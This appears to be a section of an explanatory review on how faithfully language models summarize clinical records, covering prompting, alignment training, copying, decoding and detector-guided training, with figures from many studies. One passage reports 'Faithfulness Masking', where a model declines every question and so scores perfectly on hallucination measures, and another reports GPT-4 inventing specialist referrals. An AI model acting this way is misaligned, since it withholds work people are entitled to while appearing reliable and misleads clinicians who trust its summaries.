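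The scoring is also stricter than clinical practice. It counts a summary as unfaithful for weakening "confirmed" to "claims" or adding a phrase such as "according to the document". Doctors properly do something similar when they write "patient reports that the vaccine caused her rash". When the researchers gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, between 37% and 46% of the plain-prompt summaries counted as unfaithful, mainly because of this kind of hedging. Outright reversals almost disappeared, occurring in 2 of 4,592 responses.

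Asking a model to reason before summarizing had mixed effects. It widened Llama-3.1 70B's gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points on the constructed documents, but cut the average rate of unfaithful summaries from 40.9% to 30.5% on the Reddit posts. Together with Experiment 5, these results are a reason to test whether an extra step makes summaries more faithful before relying on it.

### Is alignment training the cause?

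Zahraei and colleagues attribute these failures to alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and to avoid harmful content. Developers do this after the model has learned from a huge collection of text. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Many then use direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other.

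The researchers' best evidence comes from models whose developers published a copy after each training stage. In Tulu-3 8B, the gap was 6.3 points after fine-tuning and 26.1 after DPO. In Tulu-3 70B, it rose from 4.2 to 31.2. The gap also clearly grew in the other two models they followed this way, so preference training probably widens it.

It's less clear that the safety part of the training is responsible. To test this, the researchers trained their own model twice, once with all the usual data and once without the examples of refusals, warnings and other safety behaviour. Without those examples, the model's score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4, but the overall gap narrowed only from 21.8 to 20.2 points.

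That small change combines a decrease and an increase. On the health, science and social claims, the gap shrank from 40.4 to 32.9 points, so safety data contributes to the gap there. On plain facts and mathematics, the gap grew from 20.8 to 25.0 points. Even without safety data, DPO more than doubled the gap that fine-tuning had left.

Preference training rewards true statements, which is a simpler explanation for much of the effect. The researchers tested a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, on pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses. When the document contained an ordinary factual error, such as the sun orbiting the earth, the model scored the faithful response higher only 23% of the time. People generally want a chatbot to tell them the truth, but a summarizer should report the contents of a chart even when they are wrong. Rewarding truth would also explain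 why the gap roughly halved, from 21.6 to 10.7 points, when the researchers repeated the DPO stage with faithful summaries marked as the better answers.

The title's claim that alignment training causes the problem therefore holds if "alignment training" includes preference training in general. If the term means only safety training, the evidence supports only a partial effect, and a hospital could not expect a model without safety training to copy a chart faithfully.

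### When "not mentioned" becomes the safe answer

Telling a model to add nothing can also make it leave out things that are in the source. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into text from Balzac's novels and quizzed four models about them. Some questions asked for a stated fact, some required an inference, and others tested faithfulness, meaning whether the model recognized that the text did not contain the answer.

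The standard prompt already told the models to avoid new assumptions. The strict version added "Don't make it up" and told them to answer "Not mentioned" when the text gave no answer. The comparison therefore tests the combined effect of a firmer ban on invention and explicit permission not to answer.

Only ChatGPT-5-mini changed much. Averaged over all text lengths, its faithfulness rose from 74.1% to 89.8%, while its accuracy on stated facts fell from 96.4% to 90.3%. With the longest text it could take, its accuracy fell from 89% to 72% on stated facts and from 88% to 68% on inferences. DeepSeek-V3.2's faithfulness rose 4.5 points overall, with almost no loss of accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed.

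In one test, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten facts through a text of maximum length, mostly around the middle. ChatGPT-5-mini found six of the ten with the standard prompt and none with the strict one, yet its faithfulness score rose from 80% to 100%. The researchers call this "Faithfulness Masking", since a model that declines every question never makes anything up. A developer who reports only how often a model hallucinates could present such a model as a success.

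Answering questions about a novel is a different task from summarizing a chart. A consultation transcript is also far shorter than the texts that caused problems, though some charts are not. A chart as long as *Moby-Dick*, which has a little over 200,000 words, would be roughly 270,000 tokens, about the most that ChatGPT-5-mini could process at once.

The wording a model is told to use for missing information matters too. The prompts that Asgari and colleagues tested also told the model to write "NOT MENTIONED" in empty fields. If a patient has described a penicillin allergy and the note says "Allergies: not mentioned", the omission becomes a false statement about the consultation. The next doctor may take it to mean the patient had nothing to report.

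### Asking for accuracy

A vaguer instruction can do worse than none. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models and looked for conclusions broader than those in the original. They counted three kinds of broadening:

- dropping a quantity, so that a result about some of the patients in a trial becomes a statement about patients in general
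- moving a result from the past tense to the present
- turning a finding into a recommendation

They compared a simple request for a summary with two longer prompts. One told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the other told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. Only 20 of the original abstracts did.

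| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made five of the six models worse. Across all the summaries of abstracts, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the simple prompt. The preprint *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) suggests, without testing the idea, that mentioning inaccuracies may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant.

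Another possibility is that the instruction targeted the wrong error. A model can turn "Most of the 200 patients improved" into "patients improve" without adding a single fact, because the distortion comes from removing the limits on the original claim. An instruction to keep numbers, tenses and qualifiers would address this more directly, much as the detailed style rules did in Experiment 8. Peters and Chin-Yee had more success with lowering the temperature. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7.

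The measure counts harmless changes as well as dangerous ones. Changing "the drug reduced blood pressure" in an abstract to "the drug reduces blood pressure" will seldom mislead a doctor, but turning a trial result into a recommendation might lead the doctor to prescribe the drug to patients unlike those in the trial.

Some developers have decided that no instruction is reliable enough for certain content. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool that prepares notes for the next shift of nurses in Taiwanese hospitals. In early tests, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that did not appear in the record. The developers rewrote the prompt to forbid new values and inferences, and required a nurse to check and confirm every note. They still considered the risk unacceptable for vital signs, so they had the tool display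 the recorded figures directly instead of using the model.

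## Enforcing the restriction through copying, decoding and training

The nursing handover tool in Taiwan copies vital signs from the record, and developers can copy whole sentences the same way. They can also let the model write but change how it picks each token, train it on faithful and unfaithful summaries, or have software find and rewrite unsupported sentences. Only copying rules out new wording, while the other methods make additions less likely.

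### Copying sentences from the source

An extractive summary consists entirely of sentences or phrases copied from the source. A model may choose which ones to keep, but ordinary code does the copying, so every word comes from the source. In an abstractive summary, the kind LLMs normally write, the model chooses the words itself.

Copying keeps a chart's mistakes visible, such as the wrong "daily" for methotrexate, so a pharmacist has a chance to notice them.

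Copying also makes checking easier, but a patient who can't follow the doctor's notes gains little from an exact copy. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) point out in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* that someone checking a quotation only has to make sure it isn't taken out of context, while someone checking a paraphrase must also make sure the rewording kept the meaning. They had people evaluate answers from seven systems to four kinds of question, including requests for medical advice. As the answers moved from quotation towards free writing, people rated them up to 200% more useful but took up to three times as long to verify them.

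### How a copied sentence misleads

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, tested the assumption that copied text must be faithful. They collected 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems had produced from 100 news articles, and had two annotators check each one. They found at least one of five types of problem in 30.3% of the summaries.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
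|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reference | A word such as "she" or "that" now points to the wrong person or thing | 3.9% |
| Incomplete reference | Such a word points to nothing, or could point to several things | 15.4% |
| Incorrect link | A connecting word or sentence fragment attaches to the wrong neighbour | 1.1% |
| Incomplete link | A sentence opens with a word such as "but", and the sentence it answers is missing | 10.7% |
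| Other misleading selection | The choice of sentences leaves a false impression | 4.9% |

One article described a plan to remove rubbish from Mount Everest and mentioned that more than 200 climbers had died trying to reach the top. A system that copied fragments of sentences put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash".

Many of the problems counted in the 30.3% figure make a summary confusing but not false. Only incorrect references and incorrect links make a summary state something the article doesn't support, and they affected at most 5.1% of summaries. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 30% of abstractive summaries of the same kind of news were unsupported by their source. Copying clearly helped, but the abstractive systems in that comparison date from 2018, so its advantage over a current LLM is probably smaller.

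The system with the fewest problems took the first three sentences of each article, which usually follow on from one another. The two systems with the most problems had access to the human-written summary and picked the text that overlapped most with it, often from the middle of the article. This suggests that extracting from medical charts could cause similar problems, because the important facts in a chart are rarely all at the top. The researchers also found nine problems in 23 extractive summaries of medical papers, seven of them with references.

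An invented two-line record shows how this could happen to a patient:

> Monday: Started lisinopril for blood pressure. Her sister once had a severe reaction to penicillin. She needed adrenaline. Chest X-ray suggests pneumonia.
>
> Tuesday: Radiologist reviewed the X-ray. No pneumonia.

| Copied text | What a reader may conclude | What the copying lost |
|---|---|---|
| "Started lisinopril for blood pressure. She needed adrenaline." | The patient reacted severely to lisinopril. | The sentence that shows "she" is the sister |
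| "severe reaction to penicillin" | The patient is allergic to penicillin. | The qualifier "Her sister once had a" |
| "Chest X-ray suggests pneumonia." | The patient probably has pneumonia. | Tuesday's correction |

Every word in these extracts is copied from the record, yet a doctor who relied on them might stop a useful drug, avoid penicillin or treat an infection that isn't there. The guidelines in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* class the pneumonia error as falsification, which includes statements that were once correct but no longer are when the summary is written.

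A rule that the system must copy whole sentences would prevent the penicillin error. Copying the neighbouring sentences too would usually prevent the adrenaline error. The pneumonia error is harder to prevent, because the system has to detect that a later entry overturns an earlier one. Repairs can also require changing the copied text. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that replaced a misleading word such as "that" with the name or phrase it stood for in the article, and it corrected 16 of 28 incorrect references.

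### Choosing what to copy

Even a system that copies perfectly has to choose the right passages. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a tool they describe as "hallucination-free", which answers questions about research papers using only copied text. They tested how well models picked out the words that human annotators had marked as relevant. The measure, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most of the marked words and selects few others. The best model scored 53.6, and the best LLM scored 48.7.

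The test set had only 100 question-passage pairs, and choosing what to keep was hard for people too. For one question, the annotators kept 2% of one relevant passage and 76% of another. The tool guarantees the wording of an answer but not its completeness.

*KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) describes a similar system for questions about patient records. It finds relevant sentences in the notes and copies them into a template that an LLM drafts for each question. The system scored 42.01% in a competition and ranked in the top ten on the core measures. Copying keeps invented content out of the extracted sentences, but the LLM can still introduce it in the template. For example, if the LLM drafted "The patient received antibiotics because of" and the software filled in a sentence about a fever, the answer would state a cause that might not be in the notes.

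A developer can also let the model write freely but require an exact quotation as evidence for each claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. A program checked whether each quotation matched the guideline, allowing for ellipses and small formatting differences, and an LLM judged whether the quotations fully supported each claim.

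| Model | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims the quotations fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

The last column measures how many claims were supported by the quotations the model chose, not how many were true. When Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read for better quotations, the share of claims supported rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of its claims had support, but the model had quoted too little of it. A busy doctor who sees an exact quotation beside a claim may still assume that the quotation covers the dose as well as the drug.

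### Changing the scores as the model writes

Some developers want the model's own wording but with more weight on the source. They can intervene in the scores that determine each token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice at every step, once with the source and once without it. It then combines the two scores for each possible token:

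score = (1 + a) · s(with source) − a · s(without source)

The number *a* sets the strength of the correction, and at 0 the model behaves normally. The formula amounts to multiplying each token's usual probability by

(p(with source) / p(without source))ᵃ

and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. A token gains if the source made it likelier and loses if the model would have favoured it anyway.

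Shi and colleagues describe a model that was given a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina had won, it still answered "Two", partly because its training data predated the third win.

The same arithmetic applies when a model summarizes why a patient was prescribed metformin. Suppose the summary so far reads "metformin for" and the model is choosing between "diabetes" and "polycystic", the start of "polycystic ovary syndrome". Chart A gives polycystic ovary syndrome as the reason, while Chart B gives diabetes but mentions the syndrome elsewhere. The scores are invented, and *a* is 0.5, the value Shi and colleagues used for summaries.

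| Chart | Word | Without source | With source | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | diabetes | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 3.0 − 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.50 |
| A | polycystic | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 3.25 |
| B | diabetes | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 × 4.0 − 0.5 × 4.0 = 4.00 |
| B | polycystic | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 × 3.5 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 4.75 |

With ordinary decoding, the model picks "diabetes" 62% of the time for both charts. The correction raises "polycystic" from 38% to 68% for both, which improves the summary of chart A but worsens that of chart B. This happens because the formula penalizes "diabetes" for being likely without the chart, even when the chart supports it.

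*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) reports real errors of this kind. In one case, the question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the accompanying text named Michael Gambon. The model answered correctly with ordinary decoding, but with context-aware decoding it answered Richard Harris, the actor who had died.

They propose ignoring the source when it barely changes the model's scores and the model is already confident. This suits a system meant to give true answers better than one meant only to restate its source. In another of their examples, the text mentioned 1978 and the model correctly answered from memory that the United States normalized relations with China on January 1, 1979. The researchers count that as a success, but a model restricted to restating the source shouldn't add a date that isn't there.

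Context-aware decoding improved summaries by the older models that Shi and colleagues tested. LLaMA-30B's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on one set of news articles and from 47.7 to 66.4 on another. The gains were smaller for FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, whose larger version rose from 90.4 to 93.1 on the first set.

*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that raises the score of every token that appears in the source and leaves the other scores unchanged, with no subtraction. The simplest version adds the same amount to each source token's score. A context-aware version adds more when the source changes the model's predictions more, and a token-aware version also favours the source tokens that seem most relevant at that point. The table compares FactKB scores for context-aware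 decoding and the context-aware version of boosting.

| Model | CNN/Daily Mail articles: decoding | CNN/Daily Mail articles: boosting | BBC articles: decoding | BBC articles: boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 95.9 | 39.2 | 56.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 97.3 | 98.7 | 26.9 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.6 | 97.2 | 45.8 | 66.9 |

The gains were large for the one-sentence BBC summaries and small for the others. Three human annotators rated the token-aware version more faithful than context-aware decoding (4.31 against 3.82 out of 5) and about as fluent. The main results compare boosting only with other special decoding methods, so they don't show how much it improves on normal decoding.

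Boosting did badly when the source contradicted what the model had learned in training. In a test where researchers replaced the true answer in each document with a different name, Llama 3 8B gave the document's answer about 35% of the time with boosting and 86.5% of the time with an adaptive form of context-aware decoding. The same conflict arises when a chart lists the wrong dose.

The method also boosts words without checking whether the claims they form match the source. If a chart lists 5 mg of one drug and 50 mg of another, the simplest version boosts both numbers equally and does nothing to make swapping them less likely. The copying system that Maynez and colleagues tested was also prone to distortions.

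Both kinds of decoding need the model's scores for every token, so a hospital can't use either with a commercial model whose interface hides those scores.

### Training on a detector's corrections

Training can change the model itself. Zahraei and colleagues trained a model on pairs of faithful and unfaithful summaries. Such pairs are expensive to produce by hand in medicine, so Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues automated the work in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026).

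Their models turned the account of a hospital stay into discharge instructions for the patient. A detector program checked each draft for unsupported content, and the model rewrote the flagged parts. These steps repeated until the detector flagged nothing or the process reached a fixed limit. The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimization, using each original draft as the worse answer and its revision as the better one. The trained model writes its summary in one pass, without the detector.

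The two detectors tested were MedCAT, which matches medical terms in the summary and the source against standard vocabularies, and an LLM prompt based on guidelines called MedAlign. The table shows the errors clinicians found in Llama-3.1 8B's output. Unsupported statements are additions, and contradicted facts are distortions.

| Method | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 21 | 8 | 29 |
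| Fine-tuning on instructions written by clinicians | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Rewriting without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Rewriting guided by MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Rewriting guided by MedAlign | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Preference training guided by MedCAT | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Preference training cut additions by two-thirds but left as many distortions as the plain prompt did. The detector can't fully explain the remaining distortions, because rewriting with the same detector left only one. The counts are too small to show why the two methods differ.

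Fine-tuning on real instructions nearly doubled the errors, probably because the clinicians who wrote them drew on facts that were not in the account of the hospital stay. The BBC summaries had the same problem. Rewriting without a detector also increased a dangerous kind of error, raising the number of unsupported medications from one to six.

These results are fairly strong evidence that the method reduces additions, because two clinicians, rather than the detectors, marked the errors. They worked independently without knowing which method had produced each summary, and the team settled their disagreements. The counts do not include omissions, so a model could lower its error count by writing less. That probably didn't happen here, since the clinicians' rating for relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90 with preference training.

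The evidence is weaker when the same model supplies both the training labels and the grades. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark unfaithful phrases in summaries of news and chat conversations, then trained four small models to avoid them. In the most stable of their three methods, a flagged token to which the model assigns probability *p* adds a penalty of −log(1 − *p*). The penalty is 2.3 for a token with a probability of 90% but only 0.1 for one at 10%, so training most strongly discourages the errors the model is most likely to make.

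On chat conversations, this training raised Llama-3.1 8B's consistency grade from 4.58 to 4.75. But GPT-4o both flagged errors for the training and gave the grades, so any kind of error it misses would go undetected in both. AlignScore, a separate measure, also rose, from 0.900 to 0.918, which suggests that at least some of the improvement is real. A third measure fell slightly, but Huang and colleagues argue that it is unsuitable because it depends on token probabilities, which the training deliberately lowers. They acknowledge that the accuracy of GPT-4o's labels remains an open question.

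### Finding and rewriting unsupported sentences

Revision can also be a permanent part of the product. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026), a system for summarizing clinical notes, has five components. One selects sentences from the record, another drafts a summary from them, and a detector compares the draft with the full record. A fourth rewrites the sentences the detector flags, and a supervisor decides when to stop.

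In a survey, 23 people rated the severity of hallucinations in summaries of three clinical notes before and after this process, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were between 3.74 and 4.13 before and between 1.91 and 2.09 after. The advantage was much smaller when an LLM judge scored results on a larger set of hospital records, with the system at 1.88 and an ordinary Llama-3.2 3B at 2.11. Three notes are too few to show how often the process works, and most of the survey's raters did not report a medical degree.

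Two design choices limit what the loop can guarantee. The component that rewrites sentences receives only the selected part of the record, so it can't restore a fact that the selection dropped. The supervisor also stops when the detector flags nothing new, so if a failed rewrite leaves the same unsupported sentence in place, that sentence stays in the summary. Piya and Beheshti say that the system does not eliminate hallucinations or address subtle omissions.

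### Why translation needs other methods

None of these methods is easy to apply to translation, because almost every word of a translation has to be new. Code can copy a number or sometimes a drug name from English instructions into Spanish ones, but not "with food" or "stop after five days". The closest equivalent to copying is using sentences that people have translated in advance, which helps only when a doctor wants to say one of them.

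Context-Fidelity Boosting would harm English-to-Spanish translation, because raising the scores of words in the English source would encourage the model to leave them in English. Context-aware decoding could be used, since a model can score the next Spanish word with and without the English text. But it was tested on summaries and question answering, so its effect on translations is unknown.

Detector-guided training could work for translation with a detector that compares meaning across the two languages. A program that looks for the same medical terms in both texts would first have to match the terms between languages. When revising a summary, deleting an unsupported sentence is often safe, but a faulty sentence in a translation usually stands for something the doctor said, so deleting it would omit that information instead of correcting it.

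## Additions and omissions in summaries of patient records

Software that summarizes a patient's record retrieves notes, selects what to keep and rewords it. Each step can introduce errors, and readers often cannot tell from the summary which step caused them.

A hypothetical patient is in hospital with pneumonia, and his record contains 400 notes. In one, written two years ago, a cardiologist said that the antibiotic clarithromycin had disturbed the patient's heart rhythm and that he should never take it again.

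| Step | What could go wrong | Result in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The software never passes the cardiologist's note to the model. | No mention of clarithromycin |
| Selection | The model receives the note but leaves out the warning. | No mention of clarithromycin |
| Rewording | The model keeps the warning but garbles it. | "Heart rhythm disturbance, treated with clarithromycin" |

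The two omissions look the same to the doctor on the ward but need different fixes. A better prompt may stop the model from leaving out the warning, but no prompt can recover a note that the model never received.

### Which notes reach the model

In a preprint from August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic's summary tool for hospital inpatients across seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters and used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. For the pneumonia patient, that would be about 23 of 400 notes.

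Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which is too harsh. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes the tool as analysing "recent patient data" and highlighting important updates. A doctor who wants to know what happened overnight doesn't need a ten-year-old clinic letter. Hospital notes also repeat each other a lot, so 5.8% of the notes may contain much more than 5.8% of the facts. But no one can tell from the percentage whether the tool missed anything important without reading the other 94% of the notes.

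When software retrieves only some of a patient's notes, a summary can also be faithful to those notes but wrong about the full record. For example, the retrieved notes might list warfarin, a blood thinner, while a note the software skipped records that a doctor stopped it. A summary that lists warfarin would then match everything the model received but still be wrong. A restate-only restriction requires the system to stick to its source, but somebody still has to decide which notes the source includes.

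Developers sometimes exclude notes on purpose. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, 2026) describes a system for a group of five London hospitals. The system used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to write discharge summaries, which tell the next doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next. The team watched doctors write these summaries, then excluded some nursing notes and other entries that seemed less informative.

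Some of the remaining records were still too long for GPT-4, which could handle 128,000 tokens at once. The software split these into five overlapping pieces and asked GPT-4 to remove repeated information without changing the wording or order. The shortened pieces then replaced the original notes, so a model had already edited the record before the summarizing began. If the same dose appears on Monday and Friday, the second entry looks like a repeat, but it also shows that nobody changed the dose in between.

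Doctors were willing to sign eight of the nine test summaries, five of them only after minor changes. They judged the account of the hospital stay accurate in seven cases and complete in eight. Nine cases are too few to establish an error rate. The doctors also worked from the same notes that had gone into the prompt, so a fact recorded only in an excluded nursing note would be missing from both the summary and the notes they checked it against. They might still have noticed the omission, because they had treated these patients.

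Summaries can also omit information that the model did not have. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes Grolleau's study of MedAgentBrief at Stanford Health Care. The system used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft, refine and check each summary in separate steps, then emailed the draft to the doctor overnight. Many of the missing items were events that happened after the draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes.

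### Which facts the summary keeps

A model that receives the whole source still has to choose what to include in a summary. Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCIRCA*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn the discharge summaries of patients with a psychiatric diagnosis into dated histories. The system lists every event in the document, dates each one and then writes a shorter account. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, placed all 52 shorter accounts in the top band for faithfulness and found only five distorted claims among them. But a concept-matching program found only 51.9% of the source's medical concepts in the accounts.

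Both results can be right, because the two scores have different denominators:

faithfulness = supported claims in the summary / all claims in the summary

coverage = source concepts found in the summary / all concepts in the source

If a source makes 100 claims and a summary repeats 50 of them correctly, the summary's faithfulness is 50 out of 50, or 100%, and its coverage is 50%. If the model deletes 40 more claims, faithfulness stays at 100% (10 out of 10) while coverage falls to 10%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a judge that checks only the claims in the summary can't detect this loss.

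The coverage score probably exaggerates the loss somewhat. The matching program also failed to find more than a quarter of the summaries' concepts in the source, although the judge rated almost every claim as supported. The program probably misses some facts that the model has reworded, so some of the "missing" half may be in the summaries in different words.

Much of the rest was missing because the prompt told the model to leave out laboratory results, vital signs, examination findings, allergies and most of the patient's earlier medical history. A psychiatrist reviewing the course of an illness may not need potassium levels, but the exclusions also covered descriptions of the patient's mood, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is central to following psychiatric symptoms. They describe their specification as one view of clinical relevance. The two clinicians who wrote it also took part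 in the evaluation, so the results may understate how much doctors disagree.

In another study, doctors counted some of the same gaps as errors. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had two models summarize 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Each summary was based on a single note of about 800 words, so no retrieval was involved. They prompted the models to include only information from the note. Two doctors training in emergency medicine reviewed each summary. The table shows the percentage of summaries with at least one error of each type, for model versions from June 2023.

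| Model | Additions | Distortions | Omissions | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64% | 36% | 50% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 10% | 47% | 33% |

GPT-4, the better model, made far fewer distortions than the other model but omitted something important from almost as many summaries. Its most common omission was an abnormal examination finding, such as a cut or a heart murmur, and in two cases the reviewers objected that the summary didn't mention allergies. The CliniCIRCA prompt requires the model to omit both, so the same omissions count as errors in one study and as correct in the other.

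The reviewers weren't always sure of their judgments. One recorded a missing positive test for cocaine as an omission while noting that it was "not extremely relevant". Before discussing their differences, the two reviewers agreed on omissions 91.9% of the time, compared with 93.6% for additions and 95.8% for distortions. These rates look high partly because most sections contained no error. Each of the 200 summaries had ten sections, so if the rates are per section, as the paper's test statistic suggests, the reviewers initially disagreed about omissions in about 160 sections. The final count for the 100 summaries by GPT-4 was 64 omissions.

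Researchers can reduce the problem by deciding which facts matter before anyone reads the summary. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians defined the key facts for each hospital stay, and seven doctors voted on the summaries fact by fact. Omissions can then be counted, but only against the clinicians' list. Some disagreement remains. A single doctor's agreement with the panel had a kappa of 67%, where 0% means no better than chance and 100% means perfect agreement.

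A model can also summarize the same patient's record differently from one run to the next. Bodanki and colleagues compared 385 pairs of regenerated Epic summaries. Only 32.7% of the pairs had identical wording, and only 37.9%, including those, had the same meaning. Two summaries that differ could both be faithful, because they can keep different facts and new notes may have arrived between runs. Still, two doctors who open the tool on the same morning could get different accounts of the same patient.

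### What the model adds or changes

The San Francisco reviewers found 48 additions in GPT-4's summaries, despite the instruction not to add anything:

- 27 concerned care after the visit, such as specialist appointments, reasons to return to the emergency department or advice to continue medication
- 15 filled gaps where software had removed text to protect the patient's privacy
- 6 concerned the visit itself, including a treatment the patient never received

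A hospital would give the model the original note, so the 15 gap-filling errors are largely a product of the experiment. Of the other 33 additions, 27 were advice about aftercare. GPT-4 seems to have added this advice because discharge summaries usually end with it.

Williams and colleagues note that the invented advice was often appropriate. When they didn't count it or the gap-filling errors, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%. But even appropriate advice can mislead readers if nobody gave it. In one case, GPT-4 invented follow-up appointments with rheumatology and neurology. A family doctor reading this would probably assume that the hospital had made the referrals, and the patient might never see either specialist.

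GPT-4 produced fewer distortions, ten in all, but they were easier to believe. One summary reported a negative result as positive on an eye-movement exam that helps doctors tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem. Another presented an interim plan as the final one. A third described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker.

An emergency physician then scored each of GPT-4's errors for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or higher, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. The worst was an addition. GPT-4 filled a gap in the note with vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. The other two were omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated the stroke team, and the other left out an eye pressure measurement.

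| Error | Number | Average harm score | Share of total harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions | 48 | 0.42 | 29% |
| Distortions | 10 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Omissions | 64 | 0.67 | 61% |

The last column multiplies the number of errors by the average score. It's a crude measure, because a score of 4 isn't exactly twice as bad as a 2 and all the scores came from one doctor. But its results fit those of Asgari and colleagues, who found more major omissions than major hallucinations in the consultation notes they studied.

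The reasons for treatment decisions are especially easy to get wrong. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, includes an AI summary in which a doctor increased a patient's diabetes medication because the disease was getting worse. In the record, the doctor raised the metformin dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the patient had not yet had the repeat blood test. The summary had the correct drug and the correct change, but the false reason could lead the next doctor to raise the dose again.

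Newer models can make very few errors of this kind when they don't have to shorten the text. In the first two steps of CliniCIRCA, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed and dated 15,891 events, and human annotators checked all of them with guidance from clinicians. They found 629 errors, 608 of them in dates. The model added only seven events. About half of the few changes of meaning made the text more definite than the source, for instance by adding "twice daily" to a drug when the note gave no frequency.

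In 151 cases, the model gave too specific a date for a medicine the patient had already been taking before admission. If the date falls within the hospital stay, a reader may think the hospital started the drug, and may therefore stop it when the patient goes home.

The Epic evaluation produced a much higher error rate. Bodanki and colleagues built a detector that split each summary into small factual units and looked for hallucinations. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units in 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 units in an average summary. The detector may have been wrong about some units, and others may have distorted something in the record. The flags therefore don't prove Yesil Science's conclusion that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts.

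The team developed the detector on 30 summaries and validated it on five others. The detector agreed with doctors on 286 of the 295 units in those five (96.95%). If the same rate of disagreement held everywhere, the true share of hallucinated units would lie between about 8.7% and 14.8%, but five summaries are too few to be confident that it does. High agreement is also easy to achieve when most units are correct. If 12% of units were hallucinated, a detector that never flagged anything would still agree with the doctors 88% of the time.

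In the 147 chart summaries that Lin and colleagues cite, clinicians flagged five hallucinations, about one for every 29 summaries. The Epic detector flagged about 200 times as many per summary. The tools and records differed, but so did the method of checking. A program checks every unit, including trivial ones, while a busy clinician may miss or ignore a small unsupported detail.

### Errors in drafts that doctors used

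In the Stanford study, doctors used MedAgentBrief in their daily work for ten weeks in 2025. It wrote 1,274 drafts covering 384 hospital stays, and doctors used its text in the final summary for 219 of those stays. They gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries, reporting missing information in 25, factual mistakes in 20 and invented content in two.

Of those 100 summaries, 88 came from the 219 that doctors used and 12 from the 165 that they didn't. If doctors left some summaries unused because they were poor, the true error rates are higher. The doctors also reported the errors they happened to notice, whereas the San Francisco reviewers searched for errors section by section. A better model therefore can't explain all of the difference between the 42% of GPT-4 summaries that had additions and the 2% of MedAgentBrief summaries that did.

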